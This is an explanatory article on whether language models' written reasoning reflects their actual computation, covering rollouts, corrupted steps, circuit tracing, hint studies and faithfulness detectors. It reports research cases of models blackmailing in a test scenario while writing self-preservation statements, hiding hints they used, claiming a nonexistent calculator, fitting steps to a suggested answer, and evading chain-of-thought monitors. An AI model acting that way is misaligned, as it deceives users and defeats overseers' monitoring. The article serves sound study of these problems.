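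The same difference appeared across 20 traces for ten competition problems. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, mattered most in rollouts from each sentence. Once the model has written a plan, it will usually do the calculation that follows, so writing out the calculation changes the answer it can give immediately but not its final answer. The main results come from one model, and the researchers picked problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. If a model always solves a problem, no sentence can raise the share of correct rollouts.

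Rollouts also work outside mathematics. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and sampled a new ending after each sentence of its reasoning. The sentences that pushed the decision toward rejection included ones that described an earlier job as more senior, which made the applicant seem overqualified.

### The advantage of a step

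Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrow a measure from reinforcement learning to put a number on a step's effect. They call it the step's advantage:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the question plus everything the model has written before step t, and aₜ is the step itself. V(sₜ) is the probability that the model will reach the trace's final answer if it continues from sₜ, and Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the same probability after aₜ is added. A positive advantage means the step made the final answer more likely, whether or not that answer is correct.

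Two steps from the solution to a competition geometry problem look much alike. In one, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first check left the probability of the final answer unchanged, so its advantage was 0. The second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of the point and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent:

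A = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

In hindsight, the second sentence is more specific and so perhaps more promising, but it doesn't show on its own that there was an error. A model can point to a specific possible error and be wrong about it.

Small advantages are hard to measure. Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts at each step. When the true probability is one half, an estimate from 50 rollouts is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates is typically off by about 10. In a trace with hundreds of steps, many steps would seem to matter by chance. The researchers therefore looked for points where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, about 2 percent of steps were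 consequential, and the share was lower with thinking on.

Responses to harder problems contained more consequential steps. Nearly every response to the AIME competition problems had at least one, while responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems more often had none. Consequential steps were also less common when the prompt suggested an answer. When Qwen3-1.7B judged whether people had behaved badly in everyday disputes, 58 percent of its traces contained a consequential step. When the prompt included a suggested verdict, the model nearly always adopted it, and only 15 percent of the traces contained one.

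### Problems settled before the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of a correct answer through whole responses. With thinking turned on in Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses in which more than half of the rollouts were correct at every step rose from 24 to 61 percent. With thinking off, that share rose from 25 to 39 percent between the smallest and the largest of three models. Nearly all of this growth was matched by a fall in the share of responses in which a correct answer was never likely. Recoveries partway through contributed little. The researchers conclude that thinking and scale help mostly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

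The comparison for thinking leaves out the longest fifth or so of the traces, which were probably attempts at problems that were hard for the model. Even if none of them counted as likely to succeed throughout, the share with thinking on would still be about 49 percent, twice the share with thinking off.

The phrase "effectively solved" suggests that the model has the answer before it starts writing, but every rollout includes a full set of written steps. When forced to answer before the first step, Garcia's small model got only 1.5 percent of its GSM8K problems right. Rollouts from that same point would be correct about 56 percent of the time, because that is how often the model succeeds when it writes a full solution. Forced answers make these problems look unsolved and rollouts make many of them look settled, because the model didn't yet have the answer but was already likely to write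 the steps that would lead to it.

For the same reason, an essential step can have zero advantage. Suppose a model adding 27 and 58 always writes "carry the 1". The probability of reaching 85 is close to 100 percent before and after that step, so its advantage is zero. Without the step, the model might answer 75. Du and colleagues make this point with a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. They regard zero as the right score because the step adds nothing to what we could already predict. That is reasonable for finding turning points, but a low advantage is not evidence that a model ignores its written steps.

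### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

People who read traces, and language models that grade them, usually go by the text alone. Du and colleagues tested how well this works by asking four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step. The labels come from a limited number of rollouts, so even a perfect judge would miss some consequential steps. The researchers therefore estimated the highest achievable score. The best model reached about a ninth of that score on problems like those in the main data and about a sixth on problems from a separate competition.

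Training the judges on examples helped, but mainly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5 percent of steps that the trained judges rated most important in those responses, 55 to 60 percent were consequential, close to the maximum possible of about 61 percent. In responses with a correct answer, only 8 to 16 percent of the top-rated steps were consequential, compared with a maximum of 72 percent.

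Du and colleagues' explanation makes the good result somewhat less impressive. In wrong responses, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. Most readers would like to find the steps where the model worked out how to solve the problem, and those are in the correct responses. Larger judges might do better, although size made little difference among the trained judges. For now, a convincing account of which sentence in a correct solution was the breakthrough deserves little trust unless someone has checked it with rollouts.

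### Adding a mistake

Cutting a trace or sampling new endings leaves the earlier steps as the model wrote them, but a corruption test alters a step to see whether the answer changes. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, a model was told that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four, and was asked what share of the whole population owns at least four. It correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed the 24 to 20 in its trace and let it continue. It calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead, so the altered step affected the answer.

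The results across their eight sets of questions resemble those for cutting (see the last column of the earlier table). Mistakes changed many answers on AQuA and LogiQA but few on the easy science questions. Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the steps without changing their meaning. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, so the benefit of the steps doesn't seem to depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

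If a mistake inserted into a step doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the step, corrected the mistake, or not needed the written steps at all. Garcia recommends measuring whether the model can answer from the question alone before inserting mistakes, since a trace the model doesn't need will seem robust to any of them.

### When the model copies the last line

A changed answer also doesn't necessarily show that the model followed the steps. Suppose a researcher alters the end of the bat derivation to read "60 − 1 = 58", and the model answers 58. The model evidently used the text, but the result would be the same if it had skipped all the algebra and just repeated the last number.

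Garcia showed that this confound can account for most of what a corruption test finds. In these experiments, a model read a question with a finished solution and then gave the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the solution, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 97 to 21 percent. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. But the solutions all ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", and corrupting the last third changed that number as well. When Garcia removed that sentence and repeated the test, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent.

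Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. These are the percentages of correct answers from the same model:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong steps | 95 | 2 |

Ruining the steps lowered accuracy by 5 points when the final answer line was correct, while a wrong answer line lowered it by 60 points even when the steps were correct. The steps did have some influence, since the model followed a wrong answer line less often when the steps contradicted it. It could also work from the steps when there was no answer line, getting 58 percent of one set of problems right, compared with 6 percent from the question alone.

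The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59 percent of the time when it was the last step, but only 2 percent when Garcia moved it to a note above the question.

Larger models copied less. In the harshest version of similar tests, where the steps were correct but the last line was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 1 percent of the time. Current frontier models are probably much larger than any of these, so simple copying may be a minor problem for tests on them. It remains a serious problem for the many experiments on small open-weight models.

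The confound is also less serious in the original version of the test. Lanham and colleagues had the model continue after the mistake, so it wrote its own conclusion instead of reading one that the researchers had altered. In the television example, the wrong number could affect the answer only if the model used it in a new multiplication. Even if the model then copied its answer from its own last line, the altered step had helped produce that line. The same problem would arise only if the mistake were in the last step.

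### Edits that don't fit

Text that a researcher inserts may be something the model would never have written at that point. Macar and colleagues examined how much this matters, using a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from different reasoning traces. Neither kind changed the rate of blackmail much.

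They then sampled the model's next sentence repeatedly and used the samples that were similar in meaning to the handwritten sentences. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An experimenter who had tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning had little influence on the decision.

Macar and colleagues' explanation is that models often ignore or quickly overwrite text that doesn't fit. Their closer look at the traces only partly supports this. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for sampled ones. But the plan changed immediately after both kinds of sentence about equally often, in 65 and 67 percent of cases. The larger difference in final decisions may come from how long the new plan lasted.

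Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning is difficult because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and counted the attempts. In four reasoning models, statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

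The experiment shows that the model's decision didn't depend on writing the sentence about survival, though most people reading these traces would take that sentence as the model's reason. It doesn't show whether something like a preference for survival influenced the decision within the network, because resampling changes only the text.

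## Whether the text matches the computation inside the model

Suppose two models answer the question about the bats with the same derivation that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote, word for word. The first model computes each line from the lines above it and has no answer until the last line. The second was trained on the puzzle and retrieves 59 while processing the question, so the algebra it then writes is not how it got the answer.

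Annotators would give the two texts identical labels, so they couldn't tell the models apart by reading. Asking when the cave was a quarter full might help, but the second model could do real algebra on that question, if it hasn't seen it before, and still retrieve the answer to the original question. Forcing an early answer would show that the second model has 59 before it writes anything. That isn't conclusive either, because a model can have an answer available and still take its final answer from the text. Editing the trace is a better test. If a researcher changes 60 to 61 halfway through, the first model should end on 60, while the second may still give 59.

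The remaining evidence is inside the network. Suppose part of the second model's activity represents 59 while the model writes its first equation, and suppressing that part changes the equations that follow. Then the answer helped produce the derivation, and a reader would be wrong to treat the derivation as the source of the answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million simpler units called features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others in producing the next word. This map describes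 the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed or boosted features in the original and checked whether the output changed as the map predicted.

The simplest example is the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The map showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker one directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had evidently worked out the state without writing it down.

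For 36 + 59, the map contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path carried a one, but together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

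The last-digit feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's numbering implies a starting point in 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, similarly describes an addition circuit that solves several small problems at once. For 6 + 8, the circuit finds the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and combines them to narrow down the answer.

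Lindsey and colleagues then had Claude answer "What is 36+59?" in one word and asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before, so the explanation was wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

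The user asked for this explanation after the model had answered, so the carried 1 could not have affected the answer. If the model had written "carry the 1" beforehand, the answer might well have come from it. So although people often cite this case as proof that a model's written reasoning can't be trusted, it can't show that unprompted traces misreport how a model adds. It does show that a model can give the schoolbook account of a sum without having used the schoolbook method, so a fluent account in a trace isn't good evidence by itself of the method used. Even when a model writes a single step such as "6 + 9 = 15", it still has to compute the 15, probably with features like the ones in the map, which the trace doesn't describe.

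An explanation that comes after the answer can also be right. In another example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and severe pain, and the model had to name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then added an unprompted rationale that named preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word wasn't in the prompt, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. So the rationale correctly named an intermediate step, although the model wrote it too late to influence the answer. In a different example, the model gave a long rationale for asking a patient about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell from the map whether it had weighed one diagnosis against another.

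These examples were selected because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those maps captured only a small part of the network's computation.

### Three traces seen from the inside

The same study traced steps that Claude wrote before its answer, which is closer to the thought experiment. In one problem, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the map showed that it used the square root of 64 to find it, as its text suggested.

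Two other problems needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out in its head. In the first, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the map contained no sign of a calculation. It seems to have guessed, though the researchers note that their method could have missed something. In the second, the user mentioned having worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The map showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

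Suppressing the features for 4, or for dividing by 5, moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps ended at the new suggestion every time. The square root stayed at 8 whatever the user suggested. In the cosine trace, the model therefore started with an answer and fitted its steps to it, as the second model in the thought experiment does.

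Lindsey and colleagues knew roughly what they would find in these examples, which made the search much easier than it would be in an arbitrary trace. Their method leaves out what determines which parts of the text the network attends to, so it can show that the model used the suggested answer but not why.

### Causes that traces leave out

Outsiders can test any model by changing the suggested answer and seeing whether the model follows it, because this requires no access to the model's internals. In the usual design, which Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, researchers keep the task the same, vary only the user's stated preference, and measure how far the answer moves toward it. If the answer moves and the trace never mentions the preference, the trace has left out a cause of the answer.

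Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons for it. Across 13 sets of tasks, biases like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percent. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. They had prompted the models to write out this reasoning, and the models are very old.

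In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tried the same idea on reasoning models, which write traces without being asked. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favored one option and an answer hidden in what looked like a file's metadata. They kept the cases in which a model changed its answer to the hinted one, then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The rates were lower on harder questions. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

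The formula for comparing strategies shows how little a reader can infer from silence. Suppose that a model mentions a hint 25 percent of the time when it uses one and never when it doesn't. Then a trace without a mention multiplies the odds that the model used the hint by

0.75 / 1 = 0.75

If the odds were even before, the probability falls only from 50 to about 43 percent.

In all these experiments, researchers planted a hint to cause the answer, and questions rarely contain such hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, looked for omissions without planting anything. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is farther south than another, and then the same question with the places swapped. One answer has to be yes and the other no. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, with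 a reasonable-looking argument each time. The two arguments might use different figures for the same place. At least one of them can't be the real reason for its answer. The most likely cause is a tendency to favor yes or no on questions with that wording, which appears in neither trace.

The rates were 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The last figure does not necessarily contradict the finding that the same model failed to mention about three quarters of the hints it used. The hint experiment counted only cases where a hidden cause was known to be at work, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their pairs, including the many in which the model had learned the facts. Their method also detects a hidden cause only when it is strong enough to make the model contradict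 itself.

### When the steps have to carry the computation

Using a hint takes almost no work. A model can pick the professor's option in a single run of the network, so nothing forces the hint into the text. The case for trusting traces rests on tasks where something does. It can be put like this:

1. Some tasks need more operations in a row than the network can do in one run.
2. The result of one run can reach the early layers of a later run only through the text.
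3. So a model that solves such a task reliably must put intermediate results in the text.
4. Models use words in their traces roughly as people do.
5. So a careful reader can follow the main intermediate results.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish written reasoning that rationalizes an answer from written reasoning that computes it, and argue that older experiments mostly studied rationalization. On tasks hard enough to require written steps, the models could hide what they were doing from a second model reading the trace, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated rounds of optimization against the second model.

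In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the argument by making the hints harder to use, so that a model had to do a calculation to get the answer from them. When the calculation was too long for a single run, the traces nearly always showed it. This fits the results from Chen, Benton and colleagues, since a trace can omit a cause that needs no working and still be informative about one that does.

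The argument applies only to tasks that need written steps, and the number of such tasks is falling. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models do. A different architecture could also weaken the claim that results have to pass through the text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) discusses a press report that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model passes along as internal activity instead of words. A model that could do much of its reasoning this way could solve the same long problems while leaving very little for a reader to follow.

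### Necessary tokens with no meaning

A model may need to write tokens without needing them to mean anything. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on problems such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in modular arithmetic. The models couldn't solve the harder problems when they had to answer at once, but they could when they first wrote a row of dots. Deleting the dots would show that the answer depended on them, even though reading them would reveal nothing about how the model reached it.

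The dots weaken the argument less than this suggests. Each dot gives the network another place to compute, which helps when a problem splits into many small, independent checks, such as testing different sets of three numbers. But every dot is the same, so it can't carry a result from one run of the network to the next. Dots therefore give little help with problems in which each step needs the result of the one before, which are the problems the argument is about. The models also needed special training to use the dots, and Wei and colleagues found no benefit when they had ordinary models write dots instead of steps.

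A more serious worry is that the tokens may only look like reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of maze task as Palod and colleagues. They trained one model on correct records of the A* search and another on records that belonged to different mazes. The second model solved about as many mazes as the first, and did better on some unfamiliar mazes. The mismatched records still had the vocabulary and format of a search, and training on them clearly worked better than training on solutions alone. Even the model trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search followed by a correct path.

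Those models learned only mazes, so the words in their traces had only the meaning that the training data gave them. A large language model is first trained on human text, where "so the total is 85" is usually followed by statements that are true if the total is 85. This training strongly favors using the words in their ordinary sense. The rewording test by Lanham and colleagues also supports this, since rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy.

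Later training can weaken the connection between a model's reasoning trace and its computation. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, its term for how far a model can shape its trace on demand. OpenAI considers controllability an imperfect sign of how easy a trace is to monitor, but a model with more control over its trace could more easily write one that differs from its computation.

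On long problems, the argument seems sound for the models that researchers have tested so far. It supports reading the trace for intermediate results, such as a subtotal or the state a machine is in, but much less for how the model got from one result to the next. The two ways of computing the Catalan numbers use the same list, so the list doesn't show which one a model used. Similarly, a trace that goes from "36 + 59" to "95" leaves out the two parallel paths Claude uses to get there.

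### The path of a network's activity

Tracing features is slow, and researchers have looked for cheaper measurements that cover a whole trace. At each token, the activity of one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As the model writes, the point moves and leaves a path. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how direct the path is:

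D = distance from start to end / total distance traveled

A straight path scores 1, and one that wanders and ends near its start scores close to 0.

On harder problems the paths were less direct, which looks like a sign that the network was casting about for an answer. But long paths tend to score lower whatever the model is doing. A point that takes n equal steps in random directions ends up about √n steps from where it began, so its directness is roughly 1/√n. That is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Models write more on harder problems, so length alone could produce the whole pattern. The researchers therefore estimated how directness depends on length for each model,

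D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

where N is the number of tokens, and compared difficulty with the leftover part, ε. The relation reversed. For their length, paths on harder problems tended to be more direct.

Gjølbye and colleagues made this comparison for six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on 500 problems of each kind. Boolean satisfiability problems ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The middle correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was:

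| | Reasoning models | Ordinary counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

On programming problems, reasoning models apparently work differently as difficulty rises, rather than just working for longer. The evidence for this is weak in mathematics, and on the logic problems ordinary models behave much like reasoning models. The relation with difficulty also tended to be stronger where the text showed more changes of strategy and more remarks about uncertainty. This links the form of the steps to the network's activity, but the researchers measured both in the same traces and can't say which affects the other.

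*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measures how much a model's internal activity changes from each token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that contributed most to the computation. In reasoning models, the changes were larger in traces that ended in a correct answer. The difference was clear in mathematics and physics and much smaller in history and law, where answers depend more on recall. Length could confound this result too, because correct traces tend to be shorter, but the measure still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B's traces of similar length on MATH-500.

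Both measurements make it less likely that long traces are mere padding, at least on some tasks. But neither shows whether the words match the computation, because a model could solve a problem by one method, write down another, and still have a direct path and lively activity. Nobody knows what retrieval looks like in these measurements, so we can't yet apply them to the two models with the same bat derivation.

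### Detectors that compare text with activity

A measurement that can be put into words is easier to compare with a trace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a network's activity is disposing it to say, now or later in the text. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

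lens(h) = softmax(W J h)

Here h is the activity at one layer and one token. J records how a small change at that layer affects the activity of the final layer, averaged over a large body of text, and W turns final-layer activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues used this tool to find reasoning in the model's activity that didn't appear in its output. Averaging loses detail, however. In work they present as preliminary, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably reveals the intermediate results in a model's reasoning.

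Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS on the Jacobian lens. They compared pairs of traces for the same question, one labeled faithful and one unfaithful, to find words that the lens brought up more in one than in the other at each layer and stage of the trace. In faithful traces, words tied to the question's content stayed prominent, and words about checking became more prominent toward the end. In unfaithful traces, the content words faded early, and words about explaining and reporting became more prominent. The detector compares a new trace with these patterns.

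The researchers scored VERITAS by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful traces and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3, averaged over five sets of questions, VERITAS scored 0.749, compared with 0.607 for a test based on forced early answers and 0.575 for a language model that judged only the text. For Llama 3.1, VERITAS scored 0.737.

That is a clear improvement, but the detector is still not reliable enough to judge a single trace. If 100 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful and the detector classifies 75 percent of each kind correctly, it will flag 75 unfaithful traces and 225 faithful ones. Three out of four flagged traces will therefore be faithful.

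Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compare the text with the model's internal activity more directly. Their detector picks a few important tokens in each sentence, mainly by replacing a token and measuring how much the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions change. It then traces the features behind those tokens, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for addition. Finally, it builds two graphs in which each sentence is a node, one representing the traced features and the other the displayed reasoning. The more the graphs differ, the more likely the detector is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on four sets of questions.

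The graph of the displayed reasoning uses the network's average activity over each sentence as well as the words, so the detector compares two readings of the same network. A mismatch could mean that the text is an inaccurate account of the computation, or just that the two readings capture different things.

Both detectors were trained or scored on FaithCoT-Bench, whose labels, Shen and colleagues explain, are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness. Nobody knows what produced the answers in these traces, so a high score means that a detector agrees with judgments people could make without looking inside the model. To find out whether it detects mismatches between the text and the computation, researchers would need a great many traces where they know the computation, such as the cosine problem with the user's suggested answer.

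### Translating activity into sentences

The Jacobian lens produces single words, which a researcher still has to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe activity in ordinary sentences. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One turns a piece of activity into a description, and the other has to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activity is close to the original.

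According to Anthropic, the training checks reconstructions because they are easy to check, whereas nobody knows what a piece of activity encodes, so there is no correct description to compare against. But nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies could settle on phrases that rebuild the activity well but mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activity represented the situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. The researchers confirmed the main cases with other methods.

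The bat problem shows why that kind of confirmation matters. If 59 appeared in a description while a model was writing its first equation, the model might have retrieved the answer, or the describing copy, which is also a capable language model, might have solved the puzzle itself. Suppressing the activity and checking whether the equations changed would help to show which had happened.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was putting less effort into explaining networks completely and more into tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its activity into text was proving feasible. Anthropic already uses such translations in some of the monitors it runs on its products, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.
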